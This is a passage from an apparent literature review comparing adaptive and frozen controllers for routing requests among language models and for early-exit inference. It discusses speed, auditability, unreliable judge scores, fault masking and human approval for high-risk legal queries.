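where λ is the cost of each layer. A small network, trained in advance on labelled data, estimates how far to trust the model's confidence, so the method needs no labels after deployment. It ran 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast as the full model. Bajpai and Hanawal report a performance loss of less than 2%, although the visual dialogue score fell further, from 45.9 to 42.9.

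They also added noise to images the model had to caption. With the most noise, the full model scored 128.6 on a measure of agreement with human captions, the adaptive method 125.5, and the best of the other early-exit methods 116.9. This suggests adaptation helps with unfamiliar inputs. But they scored each noise level separately, and the method averages rewards over all past requests, so a sudden change after months of stable traffic would affect that average slowly. The reliability estimate can also go wrong on new traffic, and without labels nothing would correct it.

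### Frozen controllers and continuous adaptation

Taberner-Miller argues that a frozen router can't adapt when providers change prices and model quality after deployment. Bajpai and Hanawal argue similarly against fixed thresholds, which rely on live inputs resembling the validation data. Lee and Wong's simulation also supports updating, but their frozen router did only slightly worse than the updated ones.

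The approval methods of Dong and colleagues and of Hu and colleagues support the other approach, because a controller that later changes its rule is no longer the one that was approved. Lamaakal and colleagues take a position in between. They object to adaptation without a check on risk, but in their results, alarms without action did even worse. None of these studies tested this on live traffic.

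The main advantage of adaptation is speed. Taberner-Miller's router responded within 608 requests, which the running example receives in about nine minutes. But in her simulation, every answer got a score immediately. The running example audits only about one request in a hundred, and the router gives older scores a little less weight with every request, scored or not. At the same rate, it would be relying on the equivalent of about three scored answers. Taberner-Miller acknowledges that the rate would need retuning when scores are sparse or late. For legal questions, an adaptive controller that learns from human reviews would have to wait six days for its evidence, as the operator does.

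Frozen controllers are easier to audit. If the routing rule changes after every scored request, the version log contains no release to investigate and the operator has no old controller to replay. Regular snapshots can solve much of this. Taberner-Miller's router stores a 26-by-26 table and a list of 26 numbers for each model, so a copy for three models contains only about 2,100 numbers. The operator could save one every few minutes and replay the fixed questions through any of them. A controller built on a large neural network would take more storage and be harder to interpret.

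An unreliable reward signal is a more serious problem. The earlier judge catches 70% of the expensive model's wrong legal answers but only 40% of the cheap model's. It would report error rates of 11.5% for the expensive model and 13.8% for the cheap one, a gap of about 2 points instead of the true 15. With a frozen controller, this makes the dashboard misleading. An adaptive controller that weighs quality against cost might respond by sending every legal question to the cheap model, causing 1,350 more wrong answers a day.

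Taberner-Miller checked how much her results depended on the judge by having three models score the same answers. All three ranked the routed models in the same order on average, but the main judge and each of the others picked the same best model for a given prompt only about half the time. The main judge's picks still earned at least 97.4% of the best possible score from each of the other judges, so most disagreements made little difference to the score on these benchmarks. The test can't rule out errors that all three judges share, or a large error in a small slice.

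An adaptive controller can also hide a fault by routing around it. When Taberner-Miller repeated the Mistral test without a budget limit, average quality was 0.926, compared with 0.925 before the fault, but cost rose by 24.2%. Users were better off than if the router had done nothing. But an operator who watched only average quality would have missed the broken model, and might have kept paying for the workaround when the actual fault was a simple mistake in that model's prompt. An adaptive controller therefore needs alerts on sudden changes in option share, and regular tests that bypass it to check each model directly.

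One service can use both approaches. An operator could let the controller adapt freely on everyday requests, where mistakes do less harm and scores are plentiful. On legal questions, the controller could increase computation automatically, but reducing it would require scored answers and a person's approval. Lee and Wong similarly recommend keeping high-risk requests away from unvalidated models, regardless of the quality the router predicts. The legal slice would also need its own budget, because a shared spending limit can block the move to a better model. In Taberner-Miller's test, the strongest model's share rose by about 17 percentage points without a budget limit but only modestly with one.
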